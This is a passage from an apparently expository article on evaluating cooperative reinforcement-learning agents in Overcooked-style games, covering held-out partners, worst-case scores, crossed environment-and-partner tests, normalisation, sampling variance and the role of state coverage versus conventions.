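That last comparison is stronger evidence than the drops. A score can fall along a row because the new partner is a worse cook. Comparing scores within one column removes this problem, because every method has the same kind of partner. The row averages, which Kang and colleagues also report, leave out each method's own column, so no two methods are averaged over the same set of partners. The comparison was also not quite even, because the researchers tuned the settings of their own method for each kitchen but followed the official implementations of the others.

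The choice of partners can even reverse a ranking. Li and colleagues tested agents in a group of five, where each agent played with all the others. Four came from established methods and the fifth from their own method, COLE, which concentrates training on the partners that are hardest to work with. They repeated the test with a second version of COLE as the fifth agent. In Forced Coordination, MEP, one of the established methods, had the highest average score in the first group (79) and the lowest in the second (38).

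Li and colleagues also had each agent play from both starting positions. When paired with the human proxy in Asymmetric Advantages, agents from established methods scored nearly three times as much from the right-hand position as from the left. Testing them only on the right would have made them look much more adaptable.

### The worst partner

An average over partners can hide a complete failure with one of them. Li and colleagues call a related problem in training "cooperative incompatibility". In an MEP run they examined, the average reward kept rising, but eventually many members of the pool did better with older agents than with new ones.

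The usual remedy is to report the lowest score as well as the average. Teiletche and colleagues did this in October 2026 with four hand-scripted partners for each of four games. In Overcooked, each scripted chef does only part of the job. This table shows the team reward for agents from four training methods:

| Held-out chef | Self-play pool | FCP | CoMeDi | PopGen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
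| Loads onions only | 12 | 12 | 11 | 36 |
| Loads onions and starts the pot | 242 | 150 | 81 | 341 |
| Fetches a dish and serves | 0 | 0 | 141 | 53 |
| Waits at the pot, then serves | 0 | 0 | 112 | 53 |
| Average | 63 | 41 | 86 | 121 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 11 | 31 |

The "self-play pool" column refers to an agent that trained with four finished self-play agents, not through ordinary self-play. CoMeDi builds a pool in which each new partner must work badly with the existing ones. PopGen uses a language model to describe different styles of play and write a program for each.

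The agent from the self-play pool scores zero when paired with a chef who only serves, but its average score, about half the PopGen agent's, doesn't show this. Its training partners nearly always carried onions, so it learned to plate and serve but never to load a pot, and no soup gets made when neither chef loads one. FCP failed in the same way, because its snapshots came from the same kind of runs. Its pool here had only 12 partners, compared with 96 in the original study, so these zeros don't show that FCP fails in general.

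The worst-case score depends on the order of the calculation. Teiletche and colleagues took the lowest score with any partner in each of five training runs, then averaged those five numbers. In the rendezvous game, this gave agents from the self-play pool a worst-case score of 0.00, because every run had some partner with whom the agent never succeeded. Averaging each partner's scores over the runs first would have given a worst-case score of at least 0.40.

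Worst-case scores are also noisy. The PopGen agents' worst-case score in Overcooked was 31.2 with a standard deviation of 44.6, so some runs did far better than others. If a test includes a partner with whom no agent can score, every agent's worst case is zero and the measure can't be used to compare them.

### Choosing the test partners

These problems raise the question of which partners belong in the test. Wang and colleagues propose a way to choose them that starts by training a large number of candidates. Each candidate receives the game's normal reward plus bonuses or penalties for certain events:

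r_w = r + w · φ

Here r is the normal reward, φ records which events have just happened, such as picking up a dish, and w sets the candidate's extra reward or penalty for each event. Limits on w rule out very strange preferences, and the normal reward discourages sabotage. Each candidate trains alongside a companion that receives only the normal reward. The companion learns to work with that candidate, so it approximates the candidate's best response, the policy that gets the highest reward when paired with that candidate.

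The selection rule compares these best responses instead of the candidates themselves. For example, one candidate might fetch onions from the left-hand pile and another from the right-hand pile. They behave differently, but the best response to both is to plate and serve, so including both in the test adds very little.

For each companion, Wang and colleagues count how often each event occurs in its play and put the counts in a vector θ. They then look for the set of partners that gives the largest determinant of the matrix K, where Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ. For two partners, this is

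det K = |θ₁|² |θ₂|² − (θ₁ · θ₂)²

which is the square of the area of the parallelogram that the two vectors form. It is zero if the companions do the same jobs in the same proportions, and large if they do different jobs. There are usually too many possible sets to check, so the program samples sets at random, favours those with larger determinants, and keeps the best one it finds. It then adds a less skilled snapshot of each chosen partner.

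Wang and colleagues also change the score. They divide what the agent earns with each partner by what that partner's best response earns:

S(π, ρ, m) / S(BR(ρ), ρ, m)

An agent that earns 40 with a weak partner, where 50 is achievable, scores 0.8. If it earns 100 with a strong partner, where 200 is achievable, it scores 0.5. Unlike raw scores, these ratios separate the agent's failings from the partner's. The overall score is the average of the middle half of the ratios, so a failure with one or two partners can go unnoticed unless the tester also reports the spread.

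To check their partners against people, Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods by how well their agents did with human players, and then ranked them again with each kind of artificial partner. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical:

| Artificial test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
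| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In Counter Circuit, COLE ranked first with self-play partners but fourth with people. This is a good reason to doubt that self-play agents can stand in for people, although with only five methods and two kitchens, each correlation depends on a few differences in rank.

The selection rule can miss differences between partners that its events don't record. Suppose one partner needs a companion who circles clockwise and another needs one who circles anticlockwise. Both companions pick up the same onions and deliver the same soups, so their event counts match and the rule treats the two partners as duplicates. Unless the designer defines an event that records direction, the rule can discard the convention that Coordination Ring is meant to test. Wang and colleagues say that the events need careful work by hand and may not capture everything about real partners.

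Their benchmark also shows that some kitchens are poor tests of this kind. In Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, the methods performed about the same, and even plain self-play did well. The differences grew in kitchens that required more interaction, or when the researchers added more recipes.

### Changing how the partners are made

New partners made by the same procedure may still have a lot in common. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) therefore used different procedures to make the training and test partners. It split the controls of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The agent under test fires the main engine and its partner fires the side thrusters, so neither can land the craft alone.

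Their own partners have some human limitations. They see the game about a tenth of a second late, take more time to press a control and then to recover, and miss small changes in speed and tilt. The delay and the sharpness of perception vary from partner to partner. The other three families of partners came from FCP, a population that trained together (PBT), and pairs that learned together (MARL).

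Simmons and colleagues trained ten agents per method and tested each with fifteen partners from every family. Nearly all of the test partners were new to the agents, including those from the familiar family:

| Agent's training partners | New partners from the same family | Partners from the other three families | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constrained | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 |
| PBT | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 |
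| FCP | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 |
| MARL | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 |

The MARL drop could be due to chance. Simmons and colleagues conclude that PBT and FCP agents, unlike agents trained with constrained partners, depend on how their partners were made.

The results support a weaker conclusion. The constrained partners were the hardest for every agent, so an agent that trained with them was almost certain to do better with the others, as Simmons and colleagues point out in their limitations. This difficulty also exaggerates the other agents' losses. Without the constrained family, the published averages imply that the PBT drop shrinks from 35 points to about 10 and the FCP drop from 48 to about 22. When agents from two methods met the same partners, from families that neither had trained with, the constrained-partner agents did about as well as the PBT and FCP agents and better than the MARL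 agents.

It is still unknown whether these partners are good preparation for people. In a pilot with 20 volunteers who played alone, the constrained partners played more like the volunteers than unconstrained agents did, but their style was still well outside the volunteers' range. A study with 100 participants had ethical approval but had not taken place when the paper appeared in October 2026. It will compare how the four methods rank with people and with artificial partners, as Wang and colleagues did on a smaller scale in two kitchens.

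### What a familiar kitchen hides

Testing with held-out partners can show that an agent depends on a convention or cannot change roles. Scores alone are weaker evidence that it adapts, since a chef who does everything alone may also score well with many partners. Counting the agent's actions is a more direct test. The PopGen agent loaded 0.2 onions and served 8.1 soups per episode when it worked with the chef who loads onions and starts the pot. It loaded 5.2 onions and served no soups when it worked with the chef who fetches dishes and serves.

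An agent that works well with new partners may still be able to do so only in the kitchen it trained in. It could have learned to do whichever job its partner neglects, or to walk to a particular cell whenever its partner stands at the serving counter. Both policies produce the same behaviour until somebody moves the counter. The FCP chefs had trained with varied partners but still scored zero in 100 new kitchens, so that training did not stop them from depending on the layout. A new partner can also lead the agent into situations it never met in training, so some failures with new partners may have little to do with conventions.

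## Varying environment and partner together: the two-by-two test

Changing only the kitchen or only the partner leaves some failures hidden. The two-by-two test puts the same trained agent through all four combinations and compares the average scores. A low score points to different causes in each one:

| | Familiar partner | New partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Familiar environment** | The agent has not learned the task, so the other three scores mean little | The agent relies on its usual partner's habits, or the new partner is weak |
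| **New environment** | The agent relies on details of its training layouts, the new layouts are harder, or the familiar partner is lost in them | Any of these causes, or a difficulty that arises only when both are new |

A familiar partner can perform badly in a new layout because it is often a copy of the agent and hasn't trained there either. A tester can avoid this by training a partner on both the training and test layouts, freezing it, and letting the agent practise with it only in the training layouts. The partner can then handle the test layouts, so a drop in the score is easier to attribute to the agent.

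The design also has to be crossed, meaning that familiar partners and the same set of new partners play in every layout, familiar or new. If the new partners in the new kitchens were weaker cooks than those in the familiar ones, the bottom right score would fall for a reason unrelated to novelty.

Testing agents with both a new environment and a new partner is the closest match to many real uses, such as a household robot in a stranger's home, and it is enough to rank agents for those uses. But this test alone does not show what to fix. Three agents could each score 200 with a familiar kitchen and partner, and 40 when both are new, for different reasons. The first also scores 40 in new kitchens with its usual partner, but 200 with new partners in its own kitchen, so it needs to train in more kitchens. The second has the opposite pattern, so it needs to train with more partners. The third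 scores 200 when either the kitchen or the partner changes alone, and fails only when both change.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Two agents play in all four combinations:

| | Both familiar | New environment only | New partner only | Both new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 200 | 120 | 150 | 40 |
| Agent B | 200 | 160 | 150 | 110 |

Agents A and B each score 150 on a benchmark that varies only the partner, but B scores nearly three times as much as A when the environment is also new.

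Some of A's trouble with both new is just the sum of its separate troubles. A new environment costs it 80 points and a new partner costs it 50, so adding the losses predicts a score of 200 − 80 − 50 = 70. Alternatively, A keeps 60 per cent of its score in a new environment and 75 per cent with a new partner, and multiplying these fractions predicts 200 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 90. The actual score is 40. The joint shortfall, or the loss beyond what the separate losses predict, is therefore 30 on the additive scale and 50 on the multiplicative scale. Writing S₀ for the score with both familiar, S_E and S_P for the scores with only the environment or only the partner new, and S_EP for the score with both new:

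additive shortfall = S_E + S_P − S₀ − S_EP

multiplicative shortfall = (S_E × S_P / S₀) − S_EP

The additive prediction for B is 110, which matches its score, but the multiplicative prediction is 120. Whether B has special difficulty with the combination therefore depends on whether the effects of environment and partner are assumed to add or multiply.

The additive scale suits cases where each novelty wastes a separate block of time, as when the agent spends the start of the episode looking for the pots and later loses time in a collision. The multiplicative scale suits cases where each novelty slows down all the work, as when longer routes delay every delivery and the partner also blocks a fixed share of trips. Testers rarely know which description is right, but anyone with all four scores can calculate both versions. A's shortfall is positive on both scales, which makes it a safer finding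 than B's.

### When new layouts take the score to zero

The calculation doesn't work when an agent cannot function in the new layouts at all. Two more invented agents each score 200 with a familiar kitchen and partner, and zero in any new kitchen. With new partners in the familiar kitchen, one scores 190 and the other 60. The first is much better with unfamiliar partners, but both agents score zero when the kitchen and partner are new.

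The additive formula makes this worse. It predicts −10 for the better agent and −140 for the weaker one. Scores can't go below zero, so the weaker agent seems to beat its prediction by 140 points. The multiplicative formula predicts zero for both agents and shows no shortfall. Neither result measures how the agents treat their partners.

Zhang and colleagues tested five methods that train in a single kitchen, four of them built around varied or unfamiliar partners. All five failed in 100 new kitchens, so we cannot tell from those results which method was best with new partners.

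A tester can use layouts closer to the training layouts, so that scores fall without reaching zero, or can count smaller steps in the task. In Overcooked, a pair that fills every pot but never delivers a soup may score the same as a pair that stands still, and counting the onions loaded would distinguish them. Scores can also bunch near the maximum in an easy kitchen, which hides differences in how the agents cooperate.

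### How much was there to score?

A team may also score zero because the layout is unsolvable. In their survey of single-agent research, *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Robert Kirk and colleagues point out that a generator that places blocks at random will make some unsolvable mazes. A solvability check, such as confirming that the chefs can reach every essential object, removes these layouts.

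The layouts that remain may still have very different maximum scores. Suppose the maximum is 60 in one new kitchen and 240 in another. An agent that scores 60 and 120 averages 90. An agent that scores 0 and 192 averages 96 and ranks higher, although it failed completely in the first kitchen. Dividing each score by the kitchen's maximum gives averages of 0.75 and 0.40, which reverses the ranking.

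The usual correction needs two reference points for each layout:

normalised score = (score − floor) / (upper reference − floor)

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, describe the standard scoring scale for Atari video games, on which a random player scores 0 and an average human scores 1. For a kitchen, 0 can be the score of a pair that acts at random, and 1 the score of an oracle trained on that kitchen.

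With a new partner, the upper reference should be that partner's best response, as in Wang and colleagues' ratios, and it should be trained in the kitchen being tested. Training one for every combination of partner and kitchen takes a lot of compute. A trained reference also only estimates the maximum, so an agent can occasionally score above 1.

Normalising can change the joint shortfall as well as the ranking. Suppose that the floor is zero and that an oracle scores 200 in the familiar kitchens but only 150 in the new ones, with any partner. Agent A's 120 in new kitchens is 80 per cent of what was possible, so half of its apparent 80-point loss came from harder kitchens. Its four normalised scores are 1.00, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.27. The additive shortfall almost doubles, from 0.15 of the familiar score to 0.28. On the multiplicative scale, A still gets 44 per cent of the predicted score, because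 dividing both new-kitchen scores by the same number does not change their ratio.

### Comparing agents that face different novelties

Zhang and colleagues compared older methods, such as FCP, with CEC and their own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), which trains an agent with a pool of partners across many generated kitchens. They tested each method in the five standard kitchens, using cross-play between seeds. For every older method, they trained a separate agent in each of the five kitchens, but they kept all five out of training for CEC and CECP. All the agents therefore played with new partners, but only the CEC and CECP agents also played in new kitchens.

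Both scores in this test measure how well an agent plays with a new partner, but the FCP agent is a specialist playing in a very familiar kitchen, while the CECP agent is a generalist playing in a kitchen that is also new to it.

CECP had the higher average despite its disadvantage, which strengthens the result. If it had lost, the cause could have been either poor cooperation or an unfamiliar kitchen. The 100 additional kitchens were new to every method, but the single-kitchen methods scored at the bottom of the scale there. Comparing the ordinary CECP agent with one whose training included the five standard kitchens would measure how much the unfamiliar kitchens lowered its score.

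Each method also supplied its own partners in this test, so CECP may have scored higher partly because its agents are good at the cooking task. The tests with a human proxy avoid this problem.

Swapping the training sets gives a fair comparison without a separate oracle. The experimenter trains half of the agents on kitchens in set X and half on kitchens in set Y, then tests all of them on both sets. Every kitchen is then familiar to half of the agents and new to the other half, so harder kitchens lower both averages equally. This requires more training runs, but it separates the novelty of a kitchen from its difficulty. The experimenter can do the same with partners.

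McKee and colleagues used a simpler kind of matching in their experiments on population size. The first runs with one, two, four and eight agents all used the same training levels, and they matched the later runs in the same way. This meant that a lucky draw of easy levels could not make one population size look better than another.

### Familiar parts in a new combination

In a "both familiar" test, the environment and the partner may each have appeared in training, but never together. Kirk and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a policy trains with friction varying from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity varying over the same range while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines two values that appeared only separately in training. They call this combinatorial interpolation and distinguish it from extrapolation, in which at least one value lies outside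 the training range.

An agent can know every partner and every kitchen without having seen every combination of them. Suppose an agent trains with four partners, each in a different kitchen. It has seen only four of the sixteen possible combinations. It might have learned to go clockwise in one kitchen because its partner there always did, and would then collide there with a partner from another kitchen who goes the other way. A two-by-two test that counts all sixteen combinations as familiar would average this failure into its baseline. Randomly mixing partners and kitchens during training prevents the problem, and testing the twelve missing combinations separately reveals it.

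The survey also distinguishes factors with ordered values, such as the number of objects, from factors with unordered values, such as colour schemes. Kirk and colleagues expect extrapolation to be hardest for unordered factors. Partner identity is unordered, so calling a partner "new" doesn't indicate how much it differs from the training partners. Testers can measure that difference for an ordered factor such as reaction time. Simmons and colleagues drew their constrained partners' average thinking delays from a range of 80 to 110 milliseconds, so a tester could add a partner with an average delay of 150 milliseconds, which is 40 milliseconds above the training range.

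A generator that accepts only a random seed doesn't allow this kind of control. The experimenter can choose how many layouts to train on, but can't change the number of pots while keeping everything else the same.

### Why more episodes don't replace more partners

The kitchen layouts, partners and training runs in a test are all samples, and different ones would have given somewhat different averages. Running more episodes reduces the effect of chance within episodes, but not the effect of which layouts, partners and runs were sampled.

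Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work this out for language-model agents that attempt each of M tasks N times. If τ² is the variance of the agent's true success rate from task to task, and v is the average variance of a single attempt at a given task, the variance of the overall success rate is

(τ² + v/N) / M

More attempts shrink v/N but leave τ² alone, so only more tasks can reduce that part. A two-by-two test has several such sources at once. For a single one of its four averages, with K layouts, P partners, R training runs and N episodes for each combination of the three, the variance is roughly

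σ²_layout/K + σ²_partner/P + σ²_run/R + σ²_episode/(K × P × R × N)

where each σ² is the variance from that source. This leaves out combined effects, such as one partner doing especially badly in one kitchen. N appears only in the last term.

Suppose that one agent plays in one kitchen, that the agent's true average score varies across partners with a standard deviation of 30 points, and that its scores in single episodes with the same partner have a standard deviation of 40. With four partners and 100 episodes each, the standard error (the typical error in the average) is about 15 points, nearly all of it due to the choice of partners. It is still about 15 with 10,000 episodes per partner. Using 16 partners with 25 episodes each keeps the total at 400 episodes but reduces the standard error to about 8. An analyst who treated the original 400 episodes as independent observations would report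 a standard error of about 2.5, one sixth of the true figure.

Simmons and colleagues ran 96,000 episodes of their lunar landing game, but with only ten training runs per method and fifteen partners per family. For every kind of agent, the average scores of the fifteen constrained partners had a standard deviation of more than 100 points. The choice of partners alone therefore creates an uncertainty of about 26 points (100 divided by the square root of 15).

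They calculated their intervals with a two-way bootstrap. They drew training runs and partners at random from the originals, allowing repeats, then recalculated the result, and did this 5,000 times. The constrained-partner agents gained 63 points with partners from other families, with a 95 per cent interval from 23 to 125. Treating every episode as independent would have given a much narrower and misleading interval.

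A bootstrap cannot make up for a very small sample. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) applies the same two-way resampling to an experiment with three seeds and eight tasks. The interval excluded zero, but the researchers declined to rely on it with so few seeds and tasks. Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals based on three training runs were too narrow even when they resampled only the runs. They recommend redrawing runs separately within each task, which measures how much a result would change with new training runs on the same tasks. A claim about new kitchens and new partners also requires resampling the kitchens and partners. Zhang and colleagues kept only two partner agents out of CECP's training for testing, which is very few for a claim about new partners in general.

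Psychologists have long had a version of this problem, because they often test a sample of people on a sample of words. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, explain the standard solution, a mixed-effects model. Their main example is an experiment in which 1,020 people judged 420 words. The model estimates the average effect of the experimental condition while allowing for slower people, harder words, and people and words that respond more or less than average to the condition. For a two-by-two test, the corresponding model is

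score = average for the combination + layout effect + partner effect + training-run effect + remaining noise

The model can also let the performance lost with a new partner vary from one layout to another. It needs enough layouts and partners to estimate these effects, so with only two partners, its estimate of how partners vary is barely better than a guess. Brysbaert and Stevens note that when one sample is too small, the number required of the other rises rapidly and can become infinite, so adding layouts cannot always make up for having too few partners.

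The joint shortfall is harder to measure precisely than any single average because it combines four of them. If each of agent A's averages had a standard error of 10 and the errors were independent, the standard error of its additive shortfall would be 20. A shortfall of 30 would then have a 95 per cent interval from about −9 to 69, so it could be due to chance alone. Using the same partners, layouts and training runs across the table can reduce this error because some of their individual effects cancel in the subtraction.

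The choice of summary statistic also matters. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a few unusual tasks can dominate a mean, and that zeros on nearly half of the tasks can leave a median unchanged. They recommend the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of scores that Wang and colleagues also use, because it is steadier than a median. Evaluators still need to report complete failures separately.

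Replicating an experiment also requires new samples on both axes. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that psychologists who repeat a study draw new stimuli as well as new participants, and often more of them, because the original result may have been specific to the original stimuli. Overcooked researchers have repeatedly tested new methods and new partners in the same five kitchens, so agreement among their studies is weak evidence about results in any other kitchen.

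### What to report

- All four average scores, before and after any normalisation, and how often each score was zero.
- What "new" means on each axis, including whether new partners came from a new training method or only a new seed, and whether the test layouts came from the training generator.
- Which partners and layouts the agent met together in training.
- The floor and upper reference for each layout, and for each partner where possible.
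- The number of novelties that each compared method faced in each test.
- The joint shortfall on both scales, with an interval.
- Separate counts of layouts, partners, training runs and episodes, and which of these the interval resamples.
- The worst results by partner and by layout.

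## Why a new partner can act like a new environment

A two-by-two test varies partner and environment separately, but a new partner also changes the environment that the agent sees. For example, the new partner might leave plates on counters that were always empty in training, or stand where the agent's usual partner never stood. The agent then faces an arrangement of objects and players it has never seen, even though the map is the same.

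Training only improves a policy in the states that arise during training, so its behaviour in other states is largely a matter of luck. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) played with the agents in the online demonstration by Carroll and colleagues, and report in *OvercookedV2* that a person could bring the agents to a halt in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, by leaving plates on several counters. The agents stood in a corner or repeatedly put down and picked up an onion, even though the plates didn't conflict with any convention and the agents could still do everything needed to make soup.

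State coverage is the range of states that an agent meets in training. A new partner affects the score by taking the agent into states outside that range and by acting differently from the usual partner once they are there. Cross-play measures the combined effect, so it doesn't separate the two. The joint shortfall in the two-by-two test is similarly ambiguous, since the new partner and the new kitchen can both contribute to making a state unfamiliar.

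### A clash that isn't one

Gessler and colleagues built a toy example, the Button Game, in which poor state coverage explains the whole loss. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons. Bob sees one of 2N bulbs light up and guesses the animal. If Alice presses button a, bulb 2a lights up for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. Even numbers therefore mean "cat" and odd numbers mean "dog", whichever button Alice presses. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10.

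Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents, each an Alice and a Bob, separately in self-play. Each pair did well together, but the Bobs often failed with other Alices because they had learned only the bulbs that their own partner lit. Another Bob, trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, scored perfectly with every Alice. The ten Bobs therefore needed experience of more bulbs rather than an agreement with each Alice, even though their cross-play table looks like the result of incompatible conventions.

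### Training from other pairs' states

To find out how much of the loss in Overcooked has this cause, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten by self-play with unusual starting states. The procedure for the second group was:

1. Let every agent play with every other, and save every tenth state.
2. Train each agent with copies of itself, starting each episode from a saved state picked at random.
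3. Repeat both steps, for ten rounds in all.

Different agents met only to generate states, never to learn from playing together, and both groups trained for the same number of steps. This table gives the average scores in self-play and cross-play:

| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play / cross-play | Gap | Augmented: self-play / cross-play | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 2 | 259 / 255 | 4 |
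| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 0 | 277 / 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 118 | 269 / 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 61 | 200 / 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 104 | 184 / 140 | 44 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures with new partners in Overcooked are "largely" due to poor state coverage, and that the original game is therefore unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination. Their method nearly closes the gap in Forced Coordination but leaves 60 per cent of it in Coordination Ring and 42 per cent in Counter Circuit, although they say it nearly closes the gap in all the layouts.

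The gap understates the improvement in those two kitchens, because the augmented agents also got better at playing with their own copies. In Coordination Ring, their cross-play score of 198 is more than double the ordinary agents' 96 and close to the 214 that ordinary agents earn with copies. No augmented pair failed completely in any kitchen. So unfamiliar states account for much of the original failure, but conventions may also explain part of the remaining gaps.

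The experiment also doesn't fully separate the two causes. The saved states came from the same ten agents that later met in the test, so each agent had practised in situations that its test partners created. All ten also drew on one shared collection, which could make their conventions converge without any joint training. For example, if most of the saved states in a ring-shaped kitchen showed both chefs halfway round a clockwise circuit, every agent would have a reason to carry on clockwise. Testing the agents with a second group of ten, trained from its own collection of states, would check for this, but Gessler and colleagues tested only within each group.

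There is other evidence that conventions matter in these kitchens. Zhang and colleagues looked at CEC agents, which had trained across many kitchens, in one Counter Circuit state where the agent stands just below the right-hand pot, facing left and holding an onion. Some of the agents prefer to move left and others to turn to the pot, so training across many kitchens had not made them all choose the same action, although a difference in one state may not lower a pair's score much. Kang and colleagues found that cross-play scores fell substantially when they removed copies of the agent from its training partners, particularly in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. They attribute this to the need for stable conventions in those layouts. But training with a copy also exposes the agent to the states that arise in skilled play, so removing copies reduces its coverage of those states.

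### Kitchens where coverage isn't enough

Gessler and colleagues built a new game, also called OvercookedV2, so that success would depend on coordination. Chefs see only the cells near them, starting positions can be random, and there are several ingredients and recipes. An indicator shows the current recipe, but in the new layouts only one chef can see it. A wrong delivery can carry a 20-point penalty.

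There are three kinds of new layout, each in a simpler and a larger version:

- In **Grounded Coordination**, the chef who sees the indicator can press a button that shows the recipe to the other chef for a while, at a cost. Self-play pairs can avoid the cost with a private signal, such as an ingredient on the middle counter, which means nothing to a stranger.
- In **Test-Time Protocol Formation**, there is no such button, but the chefs learn whether each delivery was correct. They can agree on the meaning of a signal by trying a recipe and seeing whether it worked.
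- In **Demo Cook**, there is neither a button nor feedback. The informed chef has to show the recipe by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

The cross-play scores were low for all four training methods:

| Layout | Self-play | State-augmented | Other-Play | FCP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
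| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Augmented agents scored between 137 and 192 with copies of themselves, so they could do the task. But in four of the six layouts, they averaged below zero with other augmented agents. Scores also varied widely between pairs, so small differences in the table mean little.

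The exception is Demo Cook Simple, where augmentation tripled the cross-play score and cut the gap from 138 to 54. A likely reason is that the pot's contents reveal the recipe. An agent can learn to read them by seeing enough half-filled pots, without agreeing on anything with its partner.

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses only one of the new layouts, Demo Cook Simple, to test whether agents can communicate through their behaviour. A gain in that layout could come from better communication or from better state coverage, and we can't tell which until the method is tested in the other layouts or against augmented agents.

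### Unit tests for odd situations

Four years earlier, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, tried to test unfamiliar states and unfamiliar partners separately. They borrowed the unit test from software engineering, where a programmer writes down an awkward input and the correct output. Each test puts the agent in an awkward situation in a kitchen and checks whether it responds sensibly within a time limit.

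They sorted the tests by whether the right response depends on the partner:

- **State tests** have the same right answer for any partner. For example, there is a finished soup on a counter, and the agent should deliver it.
- **Agent tests** depend on what the partner is doing. For example, the partner is carrying soup to the serving counter, and the agent should get out of the way.
- **Agent tests with memory** require the agent to have noticed the partner's earlier behaviour. For example, the partner has stopped moving, and the agent should take over its jobs.

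Knott and colleagues trained agents with simulated people. Some imitated recorded human play, and others were planners programmed to choose a task and walk to it with some human-like hesitation. In some runs, they started episodes from states in recordings of two people playing, a technique they call diverse starts. They then compared the unit-test results with the average reward the agents earned with 20 held-out partners.

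The two measures often disagreed. Diverse starts generally improved results on both state and agent tests, but average reward stayed the same for agents trained with imitators and fell for those trained with planners. Someone who looked only at reward would have dropped the technique. None of the trained agents passed more than 65 per cent of the tests.

The difference between reward and robustness is clearer among the simulated people themselves. The best imitators averaged a reward of 71.8 and the fitted planners 77.7, but the imitators passed only 21 per cent of the state tests, while the planners passed 81 per cent. Reward did track robustness in some comparisons. For example, training with a population of imitators instead of a single one improved both.

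Diverse starts change the states an agent practises in without changing its partner, so the improvement on agent tests suggests that some failures with new partners are caused by unfamiliar states. The later result of Gessler and colleagues is consistent with this. In one kitchen, Center Pots, diverse starts instead lowered the agent-test scores of agents trained with a planner.

The categories do not separate skills perfectly, since a planner with practically no memory passed 75 per cent of the tests meant to require it. Knott and colleagues also left out situations in which the right action was ambiguous, such as choosing whether to fetch an onion or a dish when an empty-handed partner could fetch either. Conventions matter most in those situations, so a high score would show that an agent can handle odd states and obvious partner needs, but not that it can choose between equally good plans.

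### The layout decides which conventions exist

Conventions also depend on the layout, because a convention can only exist where the layout offers a choice. The layout also determines how much of the score a mismatch loses. In the earlier example of two chefs who each settle on clockwise or anticlockwise, a mismatch lost them the whole score, and the expected gap between self-play and cross-play was one half. If a mismatch loses them only a fraction c of the score, the expected gap is c/2.

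In a loop one cell wide, chefs who meet head-on are stuck, so c is close to 1. In an open room they step around each other. If doing so lowers the score by 4 per cent, the gap is 0.02. The agents have the same habits in both kitchens, but they would look incompatible only when tested in the loop. Knott and colleagues built kitchens with this contrast. In Bottleneck, the chefs repeatedly have to use a corridor that fits one at a time, while Room is a large empty space.

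The standard kitchens differ in the same way. Ordinary self-play agents had almost no gap in Asymmetric Advantages, where each player can complete the cooking alone, as *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) points out. Gessler and colleagues suggest that the kitchens without a gap have few high-scoring strategies.

Recipes, like walls, create conventions. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes Overcooked as a game in which many joint plans earn similar returns, so coordination is sensitive to conventions. It concerns a version with lettuce, tomatoes and chopping, where the chefs have more jobs to divide and more orders in which to do them. The description therefore need not contradict Gessler and colleagues, who say that most of the original layouts have few alternatives.

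Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* that the five standard layouts have only onions and one recipe, so uncertainty about the partner becomes "a purely spatial problem" of where it is and where it will go. They instead chose a version of Counter Circuit that also has tomatoes and allows three recipes, each needing both ingredients. The agent must use the pot's contents and the ingredient its partner fetches to work out which soup the partner is making. The corridor is still one cell wide, so the spatial problem remains.

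Their experiments also include a case in which a change to the environment changes the partner. In a cooking game called Burrito, they tested agents with partners that could see only nearby cells. Some agents had trained in a fully visible kitchen, with practice partners that could also see everything, and kept their full view in the test. Despite this extra information, those trained by GOAT, a method that generates difficult practice partners, scored 103.0, compared with 165.5 for GOAT agents trained entirely with limited views. Yang and colleagues suggest that partners with limited sight search and wait, behaviour that the GOAT agents with a full view had never met in training. They did not test this explanation, and agents trained by their own method scored about the same either way.

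### Kitchens that change who does the work

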